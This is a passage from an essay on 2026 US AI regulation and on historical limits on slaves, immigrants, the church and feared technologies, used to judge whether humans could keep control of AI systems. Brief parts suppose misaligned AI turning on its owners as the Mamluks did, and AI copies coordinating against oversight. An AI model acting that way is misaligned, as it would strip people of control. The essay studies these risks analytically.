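States did pass binding laws, starting before the break-in. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents. These include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, and developers who fail to report it face fines. The act does not limit how many decisions a company may hand to a model.

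California and Illinois added safety laws in 2026. Connecticut also passed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto it. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have made developers publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

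Trump's administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the president and the commission lack the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

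Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on it. The original 2024 law set duties for developers and users of AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Of these state laws, it came closest to regulating the control that AI systems actually have over people's lives. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May, before the original had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. The privacy group says the new version removes important safety and testing requirements. Because nobody had yet had to obey the original, the expected cost of the law and the lawsuits was enough to undo it.

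The chief economist of CCIA, a tech industry group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions about how much the laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

Congress has been less willing than the president to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators can oppose a moratorium out of fear of AI or to defend their states' powers. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November 2026 the National Governors Association issued a bipartisan statement asking Congress to leave states room to govern the use of AI in areas the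 states already oversee.

### Money in the midterm elections

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, but they disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, wanted light federal regulation in place of state laws. Its donors include the OpenAI president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter oversight. Its political arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

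| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which counted the wins while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost even though Public First had spent $15 million supporting him.

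After Leading the Future won in the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. The committee also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then publicly supported state AI regulations that the committee's donors oppose. Both networks largely stopped spending after the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS's account of an Intercept analysis of campaign records.

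The super PAC Leading the Future planned from the start to campaign on subjects other than AI. Its advertisements discussed the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its strategists evidently didn't expect to win votes by defending the technology. Their choice is better evidence of the public mood than most polls, since the committee had a lot of money at stake.

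Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Several of them had campaigned against data centres or the industry's donors. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) read the result as a warning to politicians who side with AI companies. But they also describe a strong national swing that helped Democrats win in places such as South Carolina. That swing would have elected many of the same people even if nobody had mentioned AI.

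### The argument from China

Competition with China is the main public argument for refusing to slow AI development. This competition resembles the foreign threat that outweighed the political replacement effect in Russia after the Crimean War. Leading the Future says it wants to win the race against China. In the CBS poll, most people thought the US must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted development to stop. Yet slightly fewer than half of those in the AP-NORC poll considered competing with China highly important. It seems that many voters accept the argument when they hear it but don't put it ahead of human control.

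The administration's approval of chip sales to China makes it doubtful that the race with China fully explains its resistance to regulation. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell H200 chips, which developers use to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration would hardly have approved these sales if it put staying ahead of China above everything else, but both the approvals and the resistance to regulation are what one would expect from a government that generally gives AI companies what they ask for.

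The US government can also write binding rules quickly. On 16 November 2026, nine days after a newspaper investigation into the chip approvals, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Members of both parties wanted tighter controls on chips. But four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Congress and the administration had not imposed a binding limit on what AI agents may do.

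### How much did fear of losing control achieve?

Most of the binding measures have an obvious cause other than fear of losing control. In the elections, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, which people usually complain about because of electricity, water and noise. Legislators passed the personhood bans for mixed reasons, including a dispute over rights for nature. Chip controls are aimed at China. California's reporting law is the best example of a binding rule that explicitly covers loss of control, but it predates the break-in by ten months. The accord and the companies' promises to admit evaluators most directly address machines acting without permission, but both are voluntary.

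Commercial interest could also explain some of the support for regulation. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has distinguished itself by backing tougher rules. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that differing state requirements cost small companies the most, so a large developer might accept rules that hurt its smaller rivals more. Amodei's warnings may still be sincere, but his company's political spending is weak evidence of public fear.

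Public fear could still lead to a federal law. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train the largest models. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting it so that stronger state laws remain in force. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

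The bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Based on the November results, that would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Hesitant Republicans can cite a voluntary accord to say that the problem is already being handled. Even if the bill passed, a company that met its reporting and audit duties could still let AI systems run its business.

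## Did past limits on the property and freedom of slaves, foreigners and the church hold?

No government has yet lost much by refusing to let AI systems own property, so the recent laws can't show what happens when refusing becomes expensive. Older limits can, because owners, kings and voters have often stopped people or institutions from owning things, selling their labour or holding power, even when somebody could have profited from allowing it.

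Several of these limits were grave wrongs. Enslaved people and immigrants had moral claims to freedom and equal treatment, regardless of the effect on anyone else. The comparison here concerns only whether the people who imposed the limits kept to them once they could gain by breaking them. It doesn't test those moral claims or extend them to AI systems.

A limit can fail in law, when a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, or in practice, when it stays on the books but almost everyone ignores it. A limit can also fail without changing who is in control. For example, an owner who breaks a law against letting slaves trade still owns the slaves.

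### Slaves who found their own work

Slave owners in the American South often rented slaves to other employers. Some owners found it easier to let a slave look for work, collect the wages and pay them a fixed sum, an arrangement called self-hire. Frederick Douglass, later a leading abolitionist, worked this way as a ship's caulker in Baltimore in 1838. By his own account, he had to pay his master, Hugh Auld, $3 a week whether or not there was any work. He also covered his own board, clothes and tools, so he had to earn about $6 a week to break even.

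Legislators tried to stop slaves from working and trading for themselves. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 forbade slaves to trade for themselves or raise livestock for their own benefit, and in 1782 Virginia banned them from hiring themselves out. John Schlotterbeck, a historian of rural Virginia, finds that legislators there expected slaves' independent economic activity to undermine masters' authority and threaten slavery. They had some reason to expect this, since Gabriel, an enslaved blacksmith who worked for hire around Richmond, used his freedom of movement to plan a revolt in 1800.

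White craftsmen also wanted the bans enforced. According to NCpedia's *Slave Clandestine Economy*, some in North Carolina complained in a petition that slaves were taking contracts for less than half what a white mechanic could afford to charge. Some of these slaves hired gangs of 8 to 12 others. Half a century later, enslaved contractors in the petitioners' county still had a brisk construction business.

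The historian Loren Schweninger traced self-hire by slaves through county court records and petitions, and found that prosecutions were occasional and penalties usually light. The law applied to owners, who made money by breaking it, while their neighbours bore most of the risk of a revolt. The thousand firms in the earlier example that hand their decisions to AI systems are in much the same position as the owners.

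Owners could break these laws without losing control of their slaves. When Douglass went to a religious meeting and paid Auld late that week, Auld ended the self-hire arrangement, and Douglass had no contract to enforce. He escaped to the North about a month later, so self-hire carried a risk for owners. But Zaborney argues in *Slaves for Hire* that renting out slaves strengthened slavery in Virginia overall, because it spread the use of slave labour.

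### Property that the law did not recognise

In Liberty County, on the coast of Georgia, slaves kept hogs, cattle, corn and wagons that legally belonged to their masters. They could do so mainly because planters there set each slave a daily task, such as hoeing a quarter of an acre, and left the rest of the day free. Morgan (1983), in *The Ownership of Property by Slaves in the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Low Country*, quotes a former field hand who remembered finishing as early as noon. The travel writer Frederick Law Olmsted watched a group of women who worked by the day instead and cleared only a quarter of the ground they would have cleared by the task.

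Slaves grew crops and raised animals in their free time, and sold the surplus as far away as Savannah. Without courts to protect them, they relied on everyone knowing who owned what. Penningroth (1997), in *Slavery, Freedom, and Social Claims to Property among African Americans*, describes how they kept animals in open yards, drove their wagons to church on Sundays and gave gifts publicly at weddings. Parents left livestock to their children. Joseph Bacon, a former slave, knew that slaves had no legal right to property, but said a master who took it "would have a hard time".

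Masters had reasons to leave this property alone. Slaves who fed themselves were cheaper to keep, and a master could discipline them by threatening to take away their land or free time. But another former slave, William Gilmore, remembered that masters "would not allow you to talk of your rights". Masters kept all of the formal control over the slaves' hogs, even though the slaves had much of the actual control.

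The arrangement is unusually well documented because former slaves sought compensation for property the Union army had taken. In December 1864, cavalry foraging near Savannah took slaves' food, animals and wagons. Congress set up the Southern Claims Commission in 1871 to pay southerners loyal to the Union for such losses. Its officials expected few claims from former slaves, because they assumed that people who had been property could not have owned any. Hundreds in the region filed claims, some with their former masters as witnesses.

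| Liberty County claims | |
|---|---|
| Claims filed | 208 |
| Claims by former slaves that the commission allowed | 91 |
| Average amount these claimants asked for | $332 |
| Average amount they received | $133 |

The amounts are uncertain, because claimants had a reason to exaggerate and the commission refused to pay for anything an army didn't need. The 91 were also a small share of the 6,083 slaves the county's planters held in 1860. Still, ownership wasn't confined to a privileged few. Morgan classifies 50 of 89 successful claims as those of field hands or their families. Slave drivers, who supervised the others, did best. Penningroth attributes 5 of the 17 claims above $500 to them, though they made up less than 1% of slaves in the cotton states.

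The law therefore continued to bar slaves from owning property, though many masters allowed it. Their ownership was not legally recognized until after the war, when a different government decided to pay. A review of Penningroth's later book *The Claims of Kinfolk* quotes his conclusion that nothing slaves did with their property "weakened the slave system at all". That may be too strong, given men like Douglass and Gabriel, but it fits Liberty County, where slavery ended because an army arrived.

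Legal rights didn't immediately make former slaves richer. Penningroth compared the claims of 13 former slaves with the 1870 census and found that their movable property had fallen from an average of $385 in 1864 to $119 in 1870. Soldiers had taken their animals, and freedom had given them the right to their own time but no land.

### The Roman slave's fund

Roman owners openly let slaves manage property, a practice southern legislators tried to ban. A Roman slave could not own anything, but with the owner's permission could manage a fund called a *peculium*, which might include money, a shop, a ship or other slaves. According to Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Peculium* (2013), this gave the slave some independence and let the owner take part in a business indirectly and with less risk.

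The risk was lower because creditors could normally recover from a slave's owner only the value of the fund the owner had given the slave. If the fund was 10,000 sesterces and the slave's business ran up debts of 30,000, the creditors lost the other 20,000. An owner who had authorised the deal or taken its proceeds could owe more. In *Callistus's Case*, Zwalve describes a dispute of this kind from the year 222. Callistus had made a contract with a slave, and the owner refused to pay more than the fund contained. Callistus asked the emperor whether he could sue for the rest.

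Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti (2011), in *Depersonalization of business in ancient Rome*, argue that the slave-run business served the same function as a modern corporation. Roman law restricted agency, the power to make contracts that bind someone else, so it was hard to run a business through a free manager. Romans got around this by having a slave, who was not a legal person, run the business. Several investors could own the slave together. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, 2011) analyses the incentives this arrangement created.

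This kind of joint venture was only partly like a corporation. According to a 2014 Legal History Blog summary of Fleckner's work, it ended when the shared slave died, and everything in the fund went back to the masters. Because the slave could die at any time, an investor could hardly commit money to the business for decades.

The rule that slaves could not own property nevertheless survived centuries of commercial pressure, because owners could profit from slaves' business skill without changing the rule. An owner could let a slave manage a fund, called a peculium, and take it back at any time. Among the five steps from tool to owner, a slave with a peculium is closest to the AI-run company with a responsible human, except that the slave owner's liability was usually limited to the value of the fund.

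### Why owners used rewards for some work and force for other work

Some Roman slaves bought their freedom with money they held, even though it already belonged to their owners in law. Historians dispute how many did so. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) gives an economic model of why an owner might agree.

The model separates effort from care. Force can make people dig or carry faster, and a guard can easily see whether they are doing it. But fear and anger don't help with mental work, and a resentful worker can quietly do a lot of damage. An owner therefore compares two methods. Force requires guards and risks careless or malicious damage, while rewards cost the owner part of the output but need less supervision. These made-up figures show how the choice depends on the work:

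| Work and method | Output | Guards | Damage | Reward | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch, by force | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Ditch, by reward | 90 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Vineyard, by force | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Vineyard, by reward | 90 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Slave owners use force to get ditches dug and rewards to get vineyards tended. The reward can be money, a fund to manage, free time or the prospect of freedom. The prospect of freedom has one advantage for the owner, since a slave who will be free in ten years has a reason to work carefully for all ten.

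Fenoaltea supports the distinction by estimating how much property each slave could damage. In the American South in 1860, each slave worked with about $600 of land, buildings, animals and tools, but only about $200 of that, a quarter of the price of an average slave, was easy to harm through carelessness. On a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements per slave were alone worth about as much as the slave, even after allowing for four dependants per worker. Roman vineyard owners therefore had more reason than Southern slaveholders to avoid making enemies of their workers.

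Mining is a harder test of the model because people usually think of it as brute labour. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it were free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, many slave miners gained their freedom, which Fenoaltea attributes to the care needed to recover gold from loose deposits. This explanation is reasonable, but the model has a weakness. If nobody measures beforehand how much care a job needs, researchers may be tempted to assume that any job with many freed slaves needed care.

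Philanthropy can also be mistaken for good business. John McDonogh of New Orleans let his slaves buy their freedom, and some economists had treated this as evidence that self-purchase was profitable on plantations. Fenoaltea found that McDonogh's slaves were skilled builders, and that he once refused $5,000 for a man whom he let buy himself for $600, which an owner who wanted only profit would not have done.

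If the model is right, owners have the most reason to relax limits on autonomy when work is hard to supervise. They relax the limits gradually, and only as far as is profitable. This can give those they own a great deal of independence without any right to it.

### Soldiers who took the state

Rulers who armed slaves had a different problem. Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt from 1240, distrusted his relatives and their troops. He bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, many of them Kipchak Turks, converted them to Islam and trained them as cavalry. Such soldiers were called Mamluks. Their masters usually freed them after training, so many were no longer legally slaves when they fought. But they had no family in Egypt and depended on the sultan for pay and careers, which was supposed to keep them loyal.

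In 1249, the French king Louis IX invaded Egypt, and the sultan, al-Salih, died during the advance. His Mamluks helped to defeat the invaders early in 1250. The new sultan, Turanshah, then began to promote his own followers and threatened the position of his father's Mamluks, who killed him in May. Al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, reigned briefly before a Mamluk called Aybak took the throne. For a few years the new rulers kept a child from the old dynasty as joint sultan in name. Mamluk regimes ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

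The dynasty lost control because the Mamluks had the means to take power and expected to be replaced. Salib and Goldstein expect a misaligned AI system to attack its owner for a similar reason. Property mattered little to the Mamluks' takeover, which required weapons, training and a common interest. The sultan had given them all three because he needed a better army.

Slave soldiers also killed rulers or took power outside Egypt. Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861, and a general who had been a slave founded the sultanate of Delhi in 1206. The Ottomans' slave infantry, the Janissaries, killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 and resisted military reform until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, though they never put one of their own on the throne. Many other rulers used slave soldiers and died peacefully, so the danger in any one year was probably small. But a 1% yearly risk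 of a takeover gives about a 63% chance of at least one over a century, while rulers got the benefit of better troops immediately.

### Land for a church that never died

The English Crown feared the church's wealth because lords lost income when monasteries acquired land. Under feudal law, a lord collected a payment when a tenant died and the heir took over the land. The lord could also run the estate while an heir was a child, and took it back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so its lord could never use these rights. Lawyers called such ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand".

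In 1279, Edward I's Statute of Mortmain prohibited transfers of land to religious bodies. If someone broke the law, the lord could seize the land within a year, and after that the right passed up the feudal chain to the king. A 1290 statute made land easier to sell but repeated that none could go to the church in breach of the earlier law. Landowners pushed against the rule because they wanted monks and priests to pray for their souls and would give land in return.

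The church and its donors got around the statute in two ways. One was to buy a licence from the king, which was legal, so the prohibition soon worked partly as a tax. The other was the "use", an ancestor of the modern trust. A donor gave land to a few laymen, who became its legal owners but agreed to pass all the income to a monastery. Because the statute covered only ownership, the church could benefit from the land without formally owning it.

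Parliament closed this gap in 1391, 112 years after the first statute. It required people who held land for the benefit of religious bodies to get a licence or dispose of the land, and extended the rules to guilds and towns, which also never died. But it still allowed uses that benefited private families. Landowners relied on these to avoid feudal payments on their own estates, so the men in Parliament had less reason to abolish them.

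It is hard to measure how much land the statutes kept from the church. Gifts to monasteries had become less common before 1279, and the church remained one of the largest landowners in England. But the Crown kept the power to grant, sell or refuse permission for the church to acquire land. In the 1530s, Henry VIII went much further by closing the monasteries and taking their lands. The mortmain rules stayed in force long after the fear that prompted them had gone, until Parliament abolished them in 1960.

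### Farmers who could not become citizens

California aimed its limits at Japanese immigrants, whose success as farmers alarmed white competitors. Federal law at the time let white and black immigrants become citizens but excluded most Asians, so California's Alien Land Law of 1913 could target the Japanese without naming them. It barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from buying farmland and limited their leases to three years.

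The economic pressure came from white landowners, who could charge Japanese tenants high rents and didn't want to lose them. Landowners and tenants could also renew three-year leases by signing again. Families who wanted to own land bought it in the names of their American-born children, who were citizens, and managed it as guardians. Others set up companies with citizens as the official shareholders.

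Voters approved a stricter law in November 1920 by about three to one. It banned all leases of farmland and ownership of shares in landowning companies, and barred parents from acting as guardians of their children's land. The state's supreme court struck down the guardianship rule in 1922. The US Supreme Court upheld the rest in 1923, including a ban on contracts that paid a farmer with a share of the crop. Some families kept farming under oral agreements, or under contracts that described the tenant as a hired manager.

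Federal farm censuses give a rough picture of the land that Japanese farmers worked in California:

| Year | Approximate acres |
|---|---|
| 1910 | 99,000 |
| 1920 | 361,000 |
| 1930 | 191,000 |
| 1940 | over 220,000 |

The 1913 law didn't stop Japanese farming from growing, since the acreage more than tripled in the decade around it. After the stricter 1920 law, the acreage fell by almost half. The law probably caused part of this decline, because it closed off leasing, the easiest route. But crop prices also collapsed after the First World War, and Congress ended Japanese immigration in 1924. Evasion preserved much of the farming but made it less secure.

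California law barred Japanese immigrants like Kajiro Oyama from owning farmland, so in 1934 he bought six acres near San Diego in the name of his six-year-old son Fred, a US citizen. The state did little to enforce the law against such families before the Second World War. But in 1944, while the federal government was keeping the Oyamas and other Japanese Americans away from the West Coast, California sued to take the land. The US Supreme Court ruled for the family in 1948 because the state had discriminated against Fred.

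California's supreme court struck down the whole Alien Land Law in 1952 for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Sei Fujii, a newspaper publisher, had bought a plot of land to challenge the law. Congress let Japanese immigrants become citizens the same year, and California voters formally repealed the law in 1956. The law had cost landlords money for decades, but they had found ways around it and didn't need to get it overturned.

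### Who stayed in control?

Applying the same test to all five cases separates the survival of a law from obedience to it, and both from control.

| Limit | In law | In practice | Control while the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bans on slaves' trade and self-hire | In force until slavery ended | Widely ignored | Stayed with owners |
| Roman slaves could own nothing | Stayed in force | Held, with funds that slaves managed | Stayed with owners |
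| Egypt's Mamluks served the dynasty | Old dynasty kept in name for a few years | Broken in 1250 | Passed to the soldiers |
| English limits on church land | In force until 1960 | Licensed, and evaded through uses until 1391 | Stayed with the Crown |
| California's limits on Asian farmers | Struck down in 1952 | Evaded, especially before 1920 | Stayed mostly with white landowners and voters |

The group that imposed the limits kept control in four of the five cases, though evasion was widespread in three of them. Only the Roman rule clearly held both in law and in practice. People mostly complied only in form with the southern bans, the mortmain rules before 1391 and California's law before 1920. Two limits failed in law, after people had demanded rights that the law denied them. A war ended the southern bans, and a constitutional court ended California's law. None of the five limits ended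 because the legislators who made it decided that it was too burdensome.

The dominant group could keep control while people evaded its limits, because most evasion needed help from someone in that group. The slave needed a master's permission, the monastery needed lay friends to hold the land, and the Japanese farmer often needed a landlord. These helpers wanted a share of the profit, and most did not want to give up their own position. To enforce a limit, a legislature could also put pressure on the helpers, as Parliament did in 1391.

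The limits held in four of the five cases, but that count can't be read as an 80% chance that humans would keep control of AI systems. The cases are well-known ones from very different societies, and choosing others could change the count. More cases of slave soldiers would lower it, while more cases of church land would probably raise it. The difference between the Mamluks and the others is more useful than the total. The Mamluks were the army, while Southern slaves and Japanese farmers handled crops and money in places where someone else controlled the army, the courts and the police.

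### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Slaves could not have accumulated enough property to buy out their masters. Fenoaltea's figures imply that an average slave in the South cost about $800 in 1860, so a typical successful claimant in Liberty County had owned property worth less than half the price of one slave. AI systems that reinvested their earnings could eventually own far more than any restricted group in these cases, and it might then be much more dangerous for their owners to let them keep property.

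AI systems, unlike people, can also be copied. A Roman who lost a gifted slave had to find and train another, which limited how much business any owner could hand over to slaves. A firm can run a thousand copies of an AI manager as soon as it has the computing power. If all the copies share a fault or a goal, they might act together more easily than the Mamluks, who had to trust each other with their lives before they killed Turanshah.

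AI systems may be easier to supervise than slaves were in some ways, because a company can record everything a model writes, test it in invented situations and restore an earlier version. But Fenoaltea's distinction still applies to how hard the work is to check, although pain plays no part. A firm that must review each decision loses much of the time the system saves, so it has a reason to stop reviewing where there are many decisions and mistakes are hard to see.

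The restricted people could also appeal to the humanity they shared with those who restricted them. Douglass became one of the most persuasive speakers in the country, and Fred Oyama was a citizen whose rights a court could recognise. These appeals helped to end limits that money alone had not ended. An AI system might have no valid claim of this kind, and a ban could then last longer than the slave codes did. Unlike livestock or land, however, it might persuade people even without a valid claim.

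## Did past bans on feared technologies hold?

Guns, looms and seeds can't petition a court or plan a revolt the way slaves and immigrants could, so whether a ban on a technology holds depends on the people who would gain by using it. Scholars disagree about how often such people choose not to use it.

### Can people refuse a useful technology?

In a 2015 article on technological determinism (the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes it), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that competition leaves people little choice about which technologies they use. He calls the mechanism "military-economic adaptationism". Countries and firms equip and organise themselves differently, and some methods bring more wealth or success in war. The groups that use these methods outgrow or conquer the rest, or the rest copy them to survive. Eventually nearly everyone uses the winning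 technology, including people who never wanted it. Dafoe's argument is about large systems over long periods, and a single village or firm may have far more choice.

Economic competition can take generations to have this effect. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one refuses a technology that would raise its yearly growth from 2% to 3%. After 100 years its economy would be 38% as large as the other's, and after 250 years 9%. A country with no hostile neighbours could tolerate that for a long time, whereas one with hostile neighbours could lose a war within months because of its refusal. But Bendor and Shapiro argue that chance affects war more than other areas of policy. If so, countries with better weapons win less reliably, and military competition weeds out countries that refuse useful technologies less effectively than it seems.

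Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, has collected evidence that people do refuse technologies. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments and inventors delayed, dropped or never built although they looked promising. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended without a bomb, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Maas says his longer list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he still has to check. Some look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation, and if they were the cause, the case isn't evidence of restraint.

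Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. The delay shows that people can overlook something valuable for years, but it did not result from a decision to do without penicillin.

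Her colleagues studied three technologies that people did hold back on purpose. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the results:

- Geoengineering could reduce global warming by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but scientists and activists have prevented even the experiments.
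- Nuclear power became much more expensive because of regulation. Safety oversight raised the cost of building an American plant about tenfold.
- Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. No company ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa is most unsure whether any particular person or organisation in these cases was tempted to use the technology. The world would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might have earned little more by selling them two months sooner. That possibility also makes the cases easier to reconcile with Dafoe's argument, because competition favours a technology only if its users keep enough of the benefit to get ahead of their rivals.

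Nuclear power shows how a restriction can become easier to keep. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of a plant by a constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction, so engineers learned less and plants stayed expensive. Countries that refused to build them therefore gave up less than they would have if costs had kept falling.

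### Guns in Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers for the civil wars. The American writer Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then abandoned guns. A peasant with brief training could kill a samurai who had practised with the sword since childhood, so guns threatened both the warriors' status and the rulers' safety. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had won the wars, controlled gunmaking centrally and approved the orders. Production fell, and the policy lasted until American warships arrived in 1853. Maas counts this as a 250-year ban.

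Historians of Japan dispute that the country banned guns. David Howell has shown that villagers kept many guns under the Tokugawa, largely to protect their crops from wild animals. The government registered guns and restricted who could use them, but it did not abolish them. Armies may have neglected guns because they had nobody to fight after 1638.

A similar question arises for the whole of Eurasia, where Europeans developed gunpowder weapons further than anyone else. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman argues that competition alone can't explain this, and he offers a model of military tournaments instead. In an invented example of such a contest, two lords can fight over a prize worth 100. Each pays 20 to raise an army and then buys guns, and a lord's chance of winning equals his share of the total firepower. If they are evenly matched, each spends 25 on guns, wins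 half the time and comes out 5 ahead on average, so both fight. If one lord's money buys only a third as much firepower, he would win a quarter of the time and lose about 14 on average, so he stays at home and the stronger lord takes the prize without buying any guns.

The Tokugawa were in the stronger lord's position, so weapons could have stagnated under them without any ban. Peter Turchin, who studies how large states form, similarly says that guns, which were invented in China, developed there only when the country was politically divided. Having few modern guns became a much greater disadvantage for Japan in 1853, and within about fifteen years the country was buying and making them in quantity.

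### Two bans that may never have existed

No historian has produced either of the two decrees said to have banned printing in the Ottoman Empire. Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II issued the first in the 1480s and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. They usually attribute the ban to fear of errors in sacred texts and to the interests of scribes and religious scholars. In 2017, Kathryn Schwartz traced the story to European writers, the earliest of whom wrote about a century after the supposed ban.

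Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, so any Ottoman ban on printing can only have covered texts in Arabic script, which Ottoman Turkish also used. In 1727 the sultan allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a court official, to print non-religious books in Turkish. His press published only seventeen titles. Readers may have preferred manuscripts, which were plentiful, and type for the script was expensive. In hindsight the empire lost a great deal by printing so little for so long. But if few people wanted to print, the case doesn't show whether a ban would have held against strong demand.

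Maas reports that nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Uncertainty about the law can evidently deter investors even when there is no law.

### Machines that the state protected

England's Parliament banned the gig mill in 1551–52 because it thought the machine damaged woollen cloth. Gig mills raised the surface of the cloth so that workers could shear it. Mill owners in some counties used them anyway, and some claimed that theirs were a different machine. When cloth workers who feared for their jobs tried to have the ban enforced, Parliament suspended it in 1803 and repealed it in 1809. In 1812 Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death.

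English farm workers had no legal ban on threshing machines, so they tried to impose one by force. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. Horse-driven machines raised output per worker about fivefold. In the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832, named after a mythical leader, labourers burned barns and attacked machines across England. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

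Caprettini and Voth searched newspapers and farm surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% elsewhere. This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict which parishes had machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers preferred to sow on light soil, and parishes with light soil had not been more violent before. Using only the differences in machine ownership that soil type explains, they estimate that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

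That estimate looks impossibly high next to the average of 0.3 riots per parish because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements that mentioned one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong far from manufacturing towns as near them, probably because labourers near a town could find other work.

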